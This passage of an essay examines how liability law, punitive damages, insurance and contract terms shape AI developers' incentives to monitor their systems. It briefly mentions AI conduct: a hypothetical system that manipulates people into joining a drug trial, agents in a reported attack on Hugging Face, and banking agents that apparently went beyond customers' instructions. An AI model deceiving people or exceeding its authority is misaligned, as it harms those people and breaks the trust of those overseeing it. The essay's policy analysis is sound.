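Weil wants strict liability for the most advanced AI systems. *Your AI Breaks It?* draws a comparison with keeping a tiger or blasting with dynamite, activities whose risks remain high however careful people are. Weil uses driving accidents to show why it is hard to sue over the release itself under negligence law. In those cases, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk.

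Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing *Lance v Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could reason similarly about an AI model, but it would be harder to call a general-purpose model too harmful for anyone to use if it helps millions of people and injures a few.

Weil recognises that strict liability would not help with a disaster that bankrupts the developer, and proposes punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish or deter. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer severe side effects. The company can afford to compensate them, but the deception suggests that the system might have done something far worse. Weil would make the company pay for that risk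 too.

In the monitoring example, the developer with €500,000 leaves €1.5 million of the harm from each disaster unpaid. Suppose there are ten near misses for every disaster, and monitoring reduces both by the same proportion. A court could then add €150,000 to the damages for each near miss. The developer has one near miss every two years on average without monitoring, and one every five years with it. Monitoring therefore saves €45,000 a year in extra damages. Together with the original €15,000, this brings the saving back to €60,000, so the developer now monitors.

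If there were only one near miss for every two disasters, the court would have to add €3 million each time, which the developer could not pay either. Weil accepts this limit. HeFinds that punitive damages could cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount if there were 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but doubts that they would do much about the most extreme risks if there were only ten.

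Courts would also have to put a dollar value on the risk of disasters that did not happen. The attack on Hugging Face looks like a near miss, but METR could not tell whether the agents would have done something more harmful, so any figure would be close to a guess. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's rights, so applying Weil's proposal to a careful developer would stretch that rule.

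Compulsory insurance deals with the shortage of money more directly. Suppose the law requires the developer to carry €2 million of cover, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The premium is then €100,000 without monitoring and €40,000 with it, so monitoring saves even a developer with few assets the full €60,000. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies on the model of nuclear power. Weil would not copy the American nuclear law, which caps what operators can owe. A cap may be tolerable if the aim is to compensate victims, but it removes the incentive to prevent harm above the cap.

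Insurance probably will not work without liability, according to comments published by the Institute for Law & AI (2025). The comments dispute a California working group's suggestion, in a draft report, that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they cause. If courts excused 60% of the harms in the example, the insurer would expect to pay for only 40% of them, and its discount for monitoring would shrink to €24,000.

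### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Monitoring also produces records that claimants can use as evidence. Suppose that 30% of victims could prove their case without monitoring, and 90% could with the monitor's logs. The developer would expect to pay €30,000 a year in damages without monitoring (30% of €100,000) and €36,000 with it (90% of €40,000). Spending €40,000 on monitoring would therefore make the system safer but increase the damages the developer expects to pay.

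Ramakrishnan's main worry about relying on liability is that it can discourage companies from testing for dangers. A company that tests may create evidence that its product causes harm and that it knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have long had the same incentive not to test. He thinks the problem is worse in AI because the public depends heavily on developers to discover what their systems might do. A developer can use its tests to show that it took care, but it may still decide that not testing would cost it less.

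The choice of how to release a model raises a similar problem. If customers use it through the developer's own servers, logs can show that a criminal used the model for a cyberattack. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model privately, and victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Publishing the weights can therefore reduce the developer's legal exposure even when it is the riskier choice. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would make this problem worse. Claimants must prove causation under either rule, but under negligence the developer at least risks a finding that publishing the weights was careless.

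He suggests several changes that legislatures could consider:

- extra damages if a developer failed to look for the harm it caused, or to disclose it
- extra damages if it employed no independent investigators
- personal liability for directors after a catastrophe if nobody independent had been checking for that kind of risk
- penalties for omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used

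Extra damages would change the result in the monitoring example if they were large enough and courts could tell that the developer had not monitored the system. But a developer facing bankruptcy has little reason to fear more damages. Ramakrishnan warns that such a developer may even take greater risks, hoping that a more powerful product will earn enough to keep it in business.

Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must also act before harm occurs, by requiring developers to investigate and reduce risks and by empowering officials or independent firms to check that they do so competently. In 2024 he had written in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet emerged. A monitoring requirement applies to a developer even if it could not pay for a disaster or its victims could not prove their case. But somebody has to decide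 which monitoring is worth requiring. Weil prefers liability partly because developers know far more about their systems than regulators do. That knowledge is an advantage only if developers look for problems, so Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument.

California has taken a small step in his direction. A law that its governor signed in September 2025 requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. According to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, the law caps penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They still support the law because they value the information companies must report more than the threat of penalties.

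### Insurers have been preparing to withdraw

Insurance encourages care only if insurers offer it and charge careful customers less. Many American insurers have instead asked for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts more than 60 insurers that sought exclusions that year. By April, state regulators had reportedly approved over 80% of the requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would let it refuse a claim merely because someone alleged that AI was involved.

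Insurers that have permission to exclude AI may not do so. AIG, for example, has permission but no current plans to use it, and older policies that do not mention AI generally cover it. An industry analysis from October 2025 compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, it classed 90 as excluded, nine as limited and 13 as available. Cover for bodily injury and damage to physical property was still available, so the maker of the toy robot could probably buy it, but the company behind the holiday-booking agent would have more trouble finding cover.

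Specialist AI insurance is growing from a small base. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products. Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance, and Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they govern their AI. According to CSIS, such policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay from its own funds to settle a copyright case.

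Insurers hesitate to cover AI partly because one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once, a problem Karnow's Registry would also have faced. They also cannot easily see how a customer uses AI. If the insurer in the monitoring example could not tell which developers monitor, it would have to charge them all the same premium, and an insured developer would save nothing by monitoring. The developer with €500,000 would then have less reason to be careful than it had without insurance.

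Schwarcz and Wolff think insurance against cyberattacks is the closest comparison for most AI software, and they conclude that insurers did little to reduce customers' overall risk. Insurers had little data because most victims did not have to report attacks. They judged customers' security by questionnaires that often missed important technical details, and mostly set premiums by revenue or industry, so better security often earned no discount. Attackers also changed their methods, and insurers doubled or tripled many premiums after an unexpected surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020. Lawyers supplied by the insurers sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, because the records might help someone suing the customer.

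Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives a more hopeful account, in which insurers' anxiety about cyberattacks helped to make multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) standard. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require it. Both accounts can be true, because insurers can spread a precaution that is easy to check even if they often lack good evidence about which precautions work best. It is much harder for an insurer to verify that a developer has tested an agent for unexpected changes than to check a login screen. Insurers may do better with self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and common enough to count.

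Stricter liability might also cost the public more than it is worth, even if it made developers more careful. Geistfeld points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many injured people already have health insurance. If the developer's liability insurer covers the same injuries, customers pay twice, once in their own premiums and again in the price of the product. The safety benefit would have to exceed that extra cost.

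### Contracts that leave the loss with the customer

A developer can also limit its liability by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that other model companies offer comparable terms, though several cover customers against copyright and similar claims. Suppose the developer in the monitoring example has one large customer that pays €20,000 a year and would suffer the whole €2 million loss. With that cap, monitoring saves the developer 3% of €20,000, or €600 a year.

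A contract clause that limits a developer's liability binds the customer who agreed to it, but not a stranger whom the system injures. European product liability law also stops manufacturers from using contracts to limit what they owe injured consumers. These clauses matter most for financial losses between businesses. In principle, a large customer could insist on better monitoring, but there are only a few leading model companies, and CSIS reports that even big customers accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers.

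JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* makes anyone who uses an AI agent on the bank's systems responsible for the agent's mistakes, including when it "performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it". This wording closely matches an unforeseen departure from earlier methods. The terms also preserve the bank's legal duties to its clients, so they do not settle every dispute over a lost payment. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 the bank warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details. The EU's new product liability rules would not cover a purely financial loss of this kind.

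The bank's terms are an awkward way to encourage care because they leave the loss with the customer, not the developer. The customer can take the useful precaution of refusing to hand over a password, but cannot inspect the agent's notes or retrain its model, as the developer can. The customer could still try to recover the money from the developer, subject to any limit in the developer's contract.

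Besides setting terms, JPMorgan is blocking outside agents from customers' accounts. *‘You don’t want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced the block on the same day, saying the agents were too risky for clients and the bank. Some agents had apparently gone beyond customers' instructions, although EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately confirm this. The German bank Scalable Capital allows agents, but customers must approve each trade, and the agents cannot make payments or withdraw money. Both banks are limiting what an agent can do, whatever causes it to change. Fear of liability may be one reason, but the banks also risk losing customers and damaging their reputations.

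### What lawsuits have changed

Ramakrishnan cites research finding that the reputational harm from a lawsuit deters companies more than the money they lose. He also cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, which found that private lawyers' investigations helped start some car recalls. So although lawsuits can discourage companies from looking for dangers, they can also uncover them. Negligence claims may uncover more than strict liability claims, because a negligence claimant has to find out what the company did wrong.

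Lawsuits against AI developers have begun to make similar accusations public. Several families allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week before its release in May 2024. Some developers now look for signs that a user is in distress, and Ramakrishnan suggests that the risk of being sued may partly explain why the industry takes certain risks seriously. But news coverage, new laws and ordinary concern for users could all have had the same effect. Other cases have settled without a ruling on what the developer should have done.

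Nobody seems to have measured whether AI developers that face more liability test more, monitor more or cause less harm. Comparing countries under the new European rules might not reveal even a strong effect. Finland excludes the development risk defence and Germany mostly keeps it, but a developer that sells the same software in both countries will probably test it once for both markets. Comparing the same developers before and after the rules change in December 2026 would be more promising, if they recorded how much they spent on monitoring before the change.
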